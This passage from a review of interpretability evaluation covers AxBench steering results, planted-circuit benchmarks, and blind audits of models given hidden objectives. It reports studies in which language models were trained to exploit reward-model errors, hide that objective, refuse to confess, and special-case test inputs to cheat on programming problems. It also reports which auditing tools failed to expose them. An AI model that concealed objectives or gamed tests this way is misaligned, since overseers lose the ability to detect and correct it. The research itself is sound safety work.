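Jørgensen and Hansen published their reply in May 2026, with a title that reverses that of the *AxBench* paper. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on subjects from cooking to physics.

They counted a latent as predicting that a post had a tag if the latent was active on more than a threshold share of the post's tokens. They scored each latent-tag pair with a version of F1 that does not depend on how common the tag is. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs from each forum. Then they steered Gemma-2-9B with each latent and used AxBench's judge to check the answers for the tag.

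On several forums, the average score was about the same as the LoRA score in *AxBench*, but still below the prompting score. The method was tuned only on layer 32, but it also worked at layer 17, which was held out during development. It failed on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which it could not steer well with the available SAEs.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds, because Jørgensen and Hansen also took the LoRA figure from *AxBench*, where it applies to different concepts and layers. Their tags seem to be easier concepts, since prompting scored higher on them than on the old descriptions, and LoRA might have done so too. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that easier labels can't fully explain their result, because their latents scored nearly as high as prompting on the rating for the concept alone, which they had not done with the old descriptions.

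A later result shows the risk of reusing a published score. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a LoRA for each of AxBench's 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, using the same judge and judge prompts as *AxBench*. LoRA scored 0.914, compared with about 0.64 in *AxBench* on the same model. A method that matches AxBench's 2025 LoRA score may therefore perform much worse than a better-tuned LoRA.

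The two replies also disagree about what was wrong. Arad and colleagues addressed it by selecting latents by their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen found that removing this step from their own procedure made only a modest difference. They could find many latents that steered well just by matching latents to tags, based only on what activates each latent.

That is puzzling, since SAE-A also chose latents by what activates them and gained nothing. The difference is probably that SAE-A had to supply a latent for each of 500 given concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could also choose the concepts and dropped every tag that no latent matched well. The output-score filter has a similar effect, because it removes a concept from the average when its latent fails. In a random sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of latents, and the best results on AxBench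 used a higher threshold of 0.1.

Suppose an SAE has 100 latents, of which ten steer perfectly and 90 do nothing. Its average score is 0.2. A filter that finds the ten raises the average to 2, but a user who wants one of the other 90 concepts is no better off. AxBench tests whether a method can steer towards a specified concept, so its findings are compatible with the replies, which show that some latents steer well and that researchers can identify many of them in advance.

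SAEs are appealing partly because they need no labelled examples, which might make a modest steering score acceptable. But researchers who have thousands of tagged posts could also use them to compute a difference in means or train ReFT-r1, both of which take far less compute than training an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run these methods on the same posts, so their experiment can't show that an SAE is worth having when labels are available. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs did not improve probes in that setting.

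The steering result is better evidence for a claim about interpretation. The labels came from what activates each latent, and amplifying a latent often made the model write about what its label described, so the labels are less likely to be accidents of the dataset. Jørgensen and Hansen see their method mainly as a research tool. They describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for products.

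### What the steering score leaves out

Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that the judge had marked 0 for the concept although they were clearly related to it. A latent for Spain made the model write a comment in Spanish inside a piece of code, and one labelled "training" made it fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy". Correcting these two ratings would not have changed the combined scores, because another rating was also 0 in each case. A correction would have changed the score for a latent labelled "cavalry", which turned a chicken into a horse in an otherwise passable answer. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favours one steering method over another.

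The score also covers few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. It compared how strongly each method expressed the concept with how much it harmed the model in other ways.

Some newer methods beat prompting on AxBench's own score. One, A-PSR, learns a direction together with a gate that varies the steering strength from token to token. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, it raised the concept rating by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it lowered the rating for following the instruction by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting. Across all the measures, every activation-editing method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more harm. This comparison gives every side effect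 equal weight, so a user who cares only about some of them might prefer a different method.

Yang and colleagues also trained the methods in English and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of its improvement in the combined score. A-PSR and LoRA kept about 92 per cent, ReFT-r1 66 per cent and DiffMean 46 per cent. The comparison excludes methods that improved the score by less than 0.1 in English, including SAEs.

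AxBench starts from a list of concepts, so it can't test whether a method discovers concepts that nobody has named. SAEs are supposed to be good at such discovery, and DeepMind's team kept them for that purpose after its negative results. The list came from SAE latents. ReFT-r1 and DiffMean could not have produced it, though a person could have written a similar one.

A high steering score isn't evidence of understanding either. Prompting has the best steering scores, but neither it nor LoRA reveals anything about a model's internal computation. The linear probe was almost the best method for detection but had an average steering score of 0.098, lower than that of the SAEs, so a low steering score doesn't show that a direction is meaningless. AxBench is a fair test of the claim, encouraged by the Golden Gate demonstration, that SAEs are a good way to control a model. It is a much weaker test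 of whether latents are the model's own concepts.

### Baselines in later steering papers

Researchers now use AxBench's scoring widely, but they don't always keep the comparison with prompting that made its results informative. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which introduced A-PSR, keeps the comparison and underlines every result that beats prompting. Yang and colleagues keep prompting, LoRA and full finetuning as baselines, and add a control that computes DiffMean after shuffling the training examples between the two groups.

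Others compare a new method with similar ones. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* compares its lightweight "shift adapter" with LoRA and reports scores of 0.867 for the adapter and 0.914 for LoRA. It chooses each concept's training settings using results on the other 499 concepts, so a concept's own results can't influence its settings. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applies the scoring to a new task, writing at six levels of intellectual difficulty. Its method beats a difference-in-means method and a version of itself without sparse latents on five of the six levels, though on one of them by only 1.399 to 1.389. Neither comparison shows whether prompting would work better.

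Some papers use only the scoring formula from *AxBench*. For example, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses the harmonic mean with a different judge, GPT-4.1 mini, so its scores are not comparable with those in *AxBench*.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) compares its method with an SAE baseline. On ten concepts, its method scored 0.20 and the SAE nearly zero. The SAE scored zero at every strength on all concepts except references to JSON files. Both figures use the best strength for each concept, chosen after seeing the scores, which inflates both. The new method's answers averaged 0.78 for including the concept, but they often lost fluency or ignored the instruction. SAEs scored about 0.20 in *AxBench*, so beating the SAE on this test is a low standard.

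## Testing methods on models with planted answers

A method can do well on AxBench without explaining the model. To test whether an explanation is right, researchers build a model whose correct explanation they already know. For example, if they build a network in which attention heads 2 and 7 sort a list, a method that picks out heads 2 and 5 has correctly found head 2, missed head 7 and wrongly included head 5.

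The planted answer in this example is a mechanism. Researchers can also plant only a behaviour. For instance, they can finetune a language model to flatter its users and then test whether a method reveals the flattery. They know what the model does but not how, because training determined the mechanism.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that changes the value at each position separately becomes an MLP block, and one that moves information between positions becomes an attention head. The compiler arranges these blocks and heads in layers and gives every variable its own dimensions in the activations.

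One of the programs sorts a list of different numbers. For the input 7, 2, 5, it counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0 and 1, their positions in the sorted list counting from zero. The first attention layer and the first MLP block do the counting, the second attention layer moves each number to its position, and the last MLP block does nothing. So a method is wrong if it assigns the last block a role in sorting.

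Compiled models are very different from trained ones. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction, whereas trained networks often represent many variables in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Even in compiled models, the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation used, as Miller and colleagues showed with X-Proportion.

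To make the models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses a compiled model's activations into fewer dimensions. The training penalized wrong outputs and any departure from the original model's activations at each layer. They compressed X-Proportion, one of the compiled models, from 14 dimensions to 6 without making it perform worse.

The compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original model has a separate dimension for each position and stores a number's target position by switching on the matching dimension. The compressed model seems to store the position as a quantity along a single dimension. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the mechanism exactly, even though training had rewarded the model for preserving it.

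### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) planted a circuit in a more realistic network through training. They matched each working component of a Tracr model to a component of a new network, which had extra attention heads that should play no part in the task. During training, they applied resample ablation to matching components of both models and penalized the new network if its output differed from the Tracr model's.

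A network can satisfy this penalty even if components that should not matter affect its output. Suppose the planned algorithm computes 3x + 2 in one component, and the network does this but has two other components that add x and −x, which cancel out. Inserting the planned component's activation from another input gives the expected output, so the network passes. But if x is 1 and the component that adds x is given its value for x = 5, the output changes from 5 to 9.

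Gupta and colleagues therefore added a term that penalizes such changes:

loss = ordinary error + error after swapping planned components + w × error after swapping other components

The weight w ranged from 0.4 to 10, depending on the task. They trained the main models until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on held-out data. The benchmark contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

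These networks are more realistic than Tracr's. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. They also ran ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by intervening on connections, and ablated the components it excluded. The effects on accuracy were closer to those in ordinary networks than the effects in Tracr models were.

The added realism makes the planted answer less certain. Under mean ablation, only the circuit's components affected the output, but under zero ablation some components outside the circuit did too. Gupta and colleagues say that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The training may explain the difference. It stops components outside the circuit from passing on information that changes the answer, but they can still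 supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on, which only zero ablation removes.

On the 16 main models, ACDC recovered the planted circuits significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits identified by hand, found little difference between the two. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while the simpler EAP did poorly. With only 16 models, this result does not establish that ACDC and EAP-IG are equally good.

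Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't give faithful results on large language models. This argument resembles the lower-bound argument for SynthSAEBench and has a similar weakness. EAP and subnetwork probing may have done badly because the planted networks had unusually small gradients, possibly as a result of being trained to perfect scores. If so, the two methods might not fail on an ordinary model. Each network also performs only one task, so the benchmark can't test whether a method can separate one circuit from many others.

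### A blind audit of a language model

Researchers have not compiled a full language model from a program, so tests on language models usually plant a behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The altered model was meant to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, even if users would not want it. Reward models imitate human ratings and score a chatbot's answers during training.

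The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, as well as new errors described only in a prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits. Further training taught it to conceal the objective.

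The teams knew nothing about the objective or how the researchers had planted it. Three of them received the model's weights and a sample of training data in which the invented documents made up 0.01 per cent of the general text.

| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 | Found the documents through an SAE latent |
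| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | 11 | 31 | Found them through strange behaviours and SAE latents |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 | Found them by questioning the model and searching the data |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Over 14 | Over 70 | Did not find the objective |

Team 1's result seems to favour SAEs, but its single researcher started on the same team as team 2's members. The organizers split that team after this researcher found the answer within 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only questioned the model, as team 4 did. The main difference between those two teams was therefore probably access to the training data, although another difference was that team 4's researchers came from outside Anthropic.

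Marks and colleagues later found that a simple text search could replace team 1's method. The researcher had given the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", inspected the latents that the sentence activated, and found the relevant one after almost 200 others. When Marks and colleagues used the same sentence as a search query, one of the invented documents was the 20th closest match. The search used a separate small model, so it could not have drawn on anything the audited model had learned.

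SAEs worked in some cases where the search failed. The relevant latent was active when the model exploited an error, such as by adding chocolate to a recipe, even though the recipe did not mention AI. Two such latents were also active on more than 90 per cent of the markers that open the assistant's turn. But Marks and colleagues already knew the answer when they did this analysis, and had trained the SAE on text that included the invented documents. They conclude that interpretability could help with audits in principle, but more blind tests are needed.

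*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) recreated the model publicly using Llama 3.3 70B. It replaced the original reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The new model also exploited errors that it had not practised exploiting.

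The replication's model concealed its objective better than the original did. When Marks and colleagues got the original model to write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2 per cent of the transcripts revealed the objective. When it continued ordinary text about an AI assistant, 11.4 per cent of the continuations did. Both rates were near zero in the replication, so the success of these techniques depended on how well the model concealed its objective.

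An SAE that had never seen the invented documents still had a latent that activated when the new model exploited several different errors. In the original Llama, this latent responds mainly to technical and scientific text, so its usual label might not have alerted an auditor. The researchers did not run another blind game and say they don't know whether the latent would have helped.

### AuditBench

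A blind audit by people is hard to repeat because the participants know the answer afterwards. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent instead of people and 56 models instead of one. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of praising only Anthropic researchers.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods. One used only examples of concealment, while the other, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), also penalized examples of confession. Before this training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9 per cent. After KTO, the rates were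 about 2 and 1 per cent.

The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and each configuration added at most one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent gave up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if a judge model accepted any of them. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. An agent with ten guesses can by luck name a common fault such as flattery, so the success rate with chat alone is a better baseline than zero.

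| Added tool | What it gives the agent | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated text completion | Continuations of many varied texts, outside the chat format | 58.0 |
| Automated user sampling | Many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2 |
| Automated prefilling | Many answers whose opening words are chosen in advance | 51.6 |
| None | Chat only | 35.5 |
| Petri | Results from a separate auditing program | 30.9 |
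| Honesty steering | Answers with and without a direction associated with honesty | 22.3 |

In the top three tools, a second language model writes the varied inputs, and none of the three reads the model's activations. When the agent had to write its own inputs, the same techniques scored 34.5 to 35.0 per cent, no better than chat alone.

Interpretability tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then only on examples of concealment. Success on these models averaged 46.9 per cent across five tools that read or edit activations, compared with 40.2 per cent without them. On the corresponding conversation-trained models, success was about 34 per cent with or without the tools. After KTO, the tools lowered success by between 3 and 4 percentage points on both document-trained and conversation-trained models.

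The best interpretability tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and a form of steering derived from prompts that elicit confessions. SAEs gave little benefit on average, but they helped in some cases. For example, one model expressed scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with automated text completion. The researchers had refined their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the tools may help less on a new model.

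No tool helped much on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with KTO. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best raised the success rate by only 2.1 points.

### Useful evidence and successful audits

A tool can reveal a behaviour without helping the agent identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent, by asking a judge model whether a tool's output was informative about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

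One reason is that the agent doesn't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never used it. Agents given ordinary text completion succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time on behaviours that the automated version reliably exposed in document-trained models. With prefilling, the agent often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

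Tools can also divert the agent from better strategies. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it identified another behaviour, concern for animal welfare, in 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often. Honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

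An agent may have relevant evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. SAE analysis found latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not test for this kind of cheating.

The judge in the standalone test is told the planted behaviour, so it can recognize clues whose importance would not be obvious to an agent investigating the model. The agent has to find the behaviour among many possibilities. Its success rate is a better measure of a tool's practical value, but it also depends on the agent's skill. A better agent might gain more from the same SAE, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between the two tests to narrow as agents improve.

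### Traces left by narrow finetuning

Planted behaviours may be easier to detect than behaviours that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 model organisms based on seven language models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game with a secret word, and one had learned to like cats from training on lists of numbers.

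They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and computed

δ = average of (h_finetuned − h_original)

separately for each of the first five tokens, using activations from the middle layer. They translated δ into words with two techniques. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an activation to see which words it favours, and Patchscope inserts the activation into another prompt and records the model's next word. They also steered the finetuned model with δ.

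For a model trained on false facts about baking, δ gave words such as "culinary" even though it was computed from text unrelated to cakes. When steered with δ, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text resembling a baking manual.

An agent that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified at least the broad subject of the finetuning for 91 per cent of the organisms. The best agent without the information managed 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. For more detailed descriptions of the finetuning, the figures were 30 and 1 per cent. The method detected finetuning, but Minder and colleagues treat its success as a warning about the test models. Models with broader chat training showed few or no such traces.

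They suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by favouring cake-related words everywhere. To test this, they reset each activation's component along δ to its value in the original model, using the same kind of edit as distributed alignment search. This made predictions on the finetuning documents worse in all three models tested. In two of them, it improved predictions on general text, as expected if the models had overfitted. The third model's activations had changed so much that most edits of this kind harmed its predictions, so its result on general text is hard to interpret.

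Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for identifying the broad subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, which may partly explain why the traces were weaker.

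### Planting the same behaviour in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) adjusted the training so that different models showed the same behaviour about equally often. They made 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. The planted behaviours were false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

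They used seven training methods. Six added the behaviour after normal training, using example conversations, documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, the integrated method, repeated the original model's DPO stage with some of the data altered to contain the behaviour. This is closer to how a developer might introduce a fault by accident. Within each group, nearly all the models showed the behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's.

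The researchers also trained 96 "students" on the answers of models that had the behaviour. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher. Activation oracles were much less successful on the students:

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Audits in which the oracle revealed it (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The seven training methods, on average | 41.1 |
| The integrated method alone | 10.8 |
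| Student of a conversation-trained model | 28.9 |
| Student of a document-trained model | 21.7 |
| Student of a model given DPO afterwards | 6.0 |
| Student of an integrated model | 4.8 |

Steering, the logit lens and a variant called the Jacobian lens also gave very different results depending on the training method. The ranking of the training methods often changed with the behaviour, the base model and the interpretability technique, so researchers can't correct for the training method by subtracting a fixed amount. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that chance variation between runs does not explain the results. However, the researchers tested this only on the baking models, which were generally hard to interpret.

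Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The logit lens results were closer to what Minder and colleagues found. The two studies used different techniques, and only Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour equally strong after mixing.

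Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several training methods, report how often each model shows its behaviour and match that rate across models. They also recommend adding students of DPO-trained models as difficult tests that take few resources to make. But a model that is harder to interpret is not necessarily more realistic. The integrated method imitates a real training stage, which is a reason to consider it realistic regardless of its difficulty. The case for the students is weaker because it rests on an untested explanation, Szablewski and colleagues' suggestion that students avoid the unnatural style of the original finetuning data.

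Results from small models with harmless quirks are also limited evidence about a large model that conceals a dangerous behaviour. AuditBench used much larger models and also found that success depended heavily on training, but it did not match its models for how strongly they showed their behaviours.

### Damage to general abilities

Finetuning can also harm abilities unrelated to the planted behaviour. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checking a model's general knowledge, its conversation quality and whether its reasoning and activations still resemble the original model's. They applied these checks to two published collections, *Pando* and *The Model Organism Lottery*.

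The *Pando* models follow a hidden decision tree, for example when deciding whether to buy a car. In a sample of 80, conversation quality had fallen to 86 per cent of the original model's. Their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's, scoring 47 per cent on a scale where 100 means indistinguishable. Some of the models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reasons even when asked, which makes them harder for an auditor to question than a normal chatbot.

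Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with DPO, using the same decision rules. This repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to become more useful on the models whose knowledge and conversation improved most. In 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, the logit lens likewise worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

Unrealistic training can make a test too easy or too hard. The overfitting that Minder and colleagues found gives interpretability tools an advantage, but damage to a model's general abilities may put some tools at a disadvantage. A tool's success rate on model organisms is therefore not necessarily an upper limit on how well it would do in practice.

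Wang and colleagues also planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. The Jacobian lens detected more of the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of a gender bias in models with better conversational ability (−0.40). The researchers do not claim that preserving an ability causes a tool to work better or worse.

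They recommend DPO over ordinary finetuning because it preserved more medical knowledge for all three biases. They also recommend moving the finished model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_finetuned

With q = 0.8, one model gave biased answers about as often as before. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak for the study's purposes.

Wang and colleagues' advice on mixing in unrelated data differs from that of Minder and colleagues. Mixing in chat data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one dataset, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original model. The medical models had almost no readable traces of the kind Minder and colleagues found, so mixing had little to remove. It therefore makes sense to check for such traces first and mix in other data only if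 they appear. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers could also optimize for these checks without making their models more realistic.

### A known behaviour and a known mechanism

Each of these language models has a planted behaviour but no planted mechanism. Marks and colleagues define an objective by what a model does across many situations, including new ones, and don't require the model to represent the objective internally. They also point out that another model could show the same 52 behaviours for a different reason.

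The tests on the five held-out errors make some alternatives unlikely, since a model that had learned 47 unrelated habits would probably not exploit the other five. But different computations could still lead a model to exploit all of them. One component might detect any opportunity to please a reward model, or the model might recall each error separately when its subject comes up. Both models would add chocolate to a recipe, and an auditor who reported the hidden objective would be right about both.

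An SAE latent can lead an auditor to the right objective even if researchers misunderstand its role in the model. Latents related to reward models helped two teams solve the game, but when Marks and colleagues amplified those latents, some of the behaviours they should have promoted became less likely. The researchers could not explain why.

The latent in the public replication raises the same problem. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues suggest that it reflects a common mechanism behind several of the behaviours, because it is active during all of them. They did not test whether removing the latent stops the behaviours. It might instead respond to something that accompanies many of them, such as an out-of-place technical detail, although that would not explain why it is active on film recommendations.

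The distinction also applies to the decision trees in *Pando*. Suppose the planted rule is to buy a car only if it is cheap and has low mileage. A network might check the price first and the mileage second, as the tree does, or it might check both at once and combine the results. Its answers would be the same either way, so a method that recovers the rule correctly predicts the answers but doesn't show that the network follows the tree's steps.

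*Tracr* and *InterpBench* can test claims about mechanisms because their planted answers specify what particular components do. Gupta and colleagues suggest extending this approach by planting several circuits in one network and specifying directions in the activations instead of whole attention heads. Researchers could then use finetuned language models to test whether a method detects behaviours in realistic settings, and networks with planted circuits to test whether its account of the computation is correct.

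## How widely the checks are used

How common the five validation checks are today is unknown, because no recent survey of interpretability research counts how often papers run them. The surveys measure broader habits, such as whether a paper claims any test of faithfulness. Many papers from 2025 and 2026 run at least one of the checks, but these examples don't show how many papers leave them out. Citation counts don't measure use either, because a paper can cite a check without running it.

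### A count of older papers

The most direct count covers papers published between 2014 and 2020. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 361 papers on explainable AI and listed which of them used each kind of automatic test. These are some of the totals:

| Test | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compare the explanation with what experts would expect | 62 |
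| Remove input features in order of importance and measure the effect on the output | 31 |
| Use artificial data designed so that the model must follow a known rule | 18 |
| Apply the method to a model simple enough to read directly | 7 |
| Randomize the model's weights | 5 |
| Randomize the training labels | 3 |

The most common test in the table measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The last two are the tests that Adebayo and colleagues proposed for saliency maps. The two above them are forms of planted ground truth, which a total of 25 papers (about 7 per cent) used.

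These totals are a poor guide to current practice. The weight test appeared only in 2018, and it doesn't suit every kind of explanation in the review. The list has no entry for control tasks, and it predates SAEBench and AxBench.

Evaluation in general was becoming more common. Of the 312 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that introduced a new method, 58 per cent measured its quality with numbers and 33 per cent offered only selected examples. The share using numbers had risen slightly over the years, and the share offering only examples had fallen.

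A later review, *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on automatic ways to evaluate explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, but it describes evaluation as inconsistent and rarely systematic. These totals show how many tests researchers can choose from but give little evidence of how often they use each one.

### What recent papers claim to test

The largest recent count comes from the 2026 position paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues on the foundations of explainability research. They used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers. The papers came from six meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences, between 2023 and 2025.

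On average across the six meetings, 56 per cent of papers claimed to test the faithfulness of their explanations with experiments, and 74 per cent claimed to compare their work with existing methods. The share claiming a faithfulness experiment ranged from 49 to 63 per cent, and was similar in smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference in 2025.

Moshkovitz and colleagues stress that the language model recorded what papers claimed and did not judge whether their experiments were sound. A "faithfulness experiment" might be a weight randomization test or a simple deletion test. A paper that compared a new SAE with an older one would count as making a comparison, even if it left out random dictionaries and prompting. Use of the checks could also be higher than 56 per cent, because a paper could include a control task without calling it a test of faithfulness.

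A missing experiment is not always an oversight. About half of the papers claimed to focus mainly on models that are interpretable by construction, such as short lists of rules. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider explanations of such models faithful by definition, though Jacovi and Goldberg would hold them to the same standard as any other explanation.

The language model's answers may also contain errors. The researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and reached the same answer on 22 (88 per cent). With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. The sample also averages little more than one answer for each of the 20 questions, so it can't show how accurate the 56 per cent figure is.

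### What practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Respondents could choose several answers to the question of how they had evaluated the explanations' correctness:

| Answer | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1 |
| Ran sanity checks relevant to the problem domain | 38.2 |
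| Used a clear quantitative metric | 35.3 |
| Did not evaluate them, but expected them to be correct because they matched expectations | 14.7 |
| Ran a user study | 11.8 |
| Did not evaluate them, and was not sure whether they were correct | 8.8 |

The two groups that did no evaluation total eight people, or 23.5 per cent. The 38.2 per cent who ran sanity checks may not have run tests like those of Adebayo and colleagues, because the question asked about checks "relevant to the problem domain". A doctor who confirmed that a pneumonia classifier's saliency map highlighted the lungs could have chosen this answer, although an edge detector might pass the same check.

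The survey is even weaker evidence about language model research. Only four of the 34 respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, which studies models' internal mechanisms, while 24 had used methods that score input features. About 70 per cent worked in academia. The researchers also warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond.

### Assumptions behind causal claims

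*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines whether papers state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal claim. For example, a researcher who patches a component's activation and sees the output change may conclude that the model normally uses that component for the task. This assumes that the patch did not activate another, usually dormant pathway.

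Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, probes and related methods. None had a section listing its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. By their coding, none had a falsifiability test, but three had a partial substitute, such as an analysis of how sensitive the results were to a change in the method. One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so they do not present the results as an estimate for the field.

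A paper may have run a validation check even if the audit records no falsifiability test for it. The audit records none for Anthropic's first SAE paper, one of the ten, although that paper's comparison with a random-weights model could have counted against its interpretation of the latents.

A second paper in the sample also came from Anthropic. These papers and the negative results published by Google DeepMind's team show that AI companies sometimes report controls and unfavourable comparisons. But these examples are too few and too prominent to show what the companies routinely do.

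Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Again, the coders recorded no section on identification assumptions in any paper. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, and an abstract rarely shows what sections a paper has. This result is therefore much weaker evidence than the one for the ten papers, whose main text the first coder had searched.

The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.52 for falsifiability tests but only 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The second figure was low partly because the coders disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counted as disclosure.

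More broadly, the audit found that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how disagreements were settled, used a good validation score to support a causal claim without explaining why the score supports it. For instance, successful steering with an SAE latent can't show that the SAE has found the model's own units. In 2025, Leask and colleagues found evidence against the assumption that SAEs find these units. About a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

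### What running the code reveals

A paper may report a check that readers can't reproduce. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Story is Not the Science* using MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a study, runs its code and tries to extend its findings to new models or data. They applied it to 30 mechanistic interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten written by people.

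Three experts, all co-authors of the paper, reviewed the projects with the same checklist, one expert per project. They found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. When it could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report, its agreement with the experts fell from more than 80 per cent to about 45 per cent on average.

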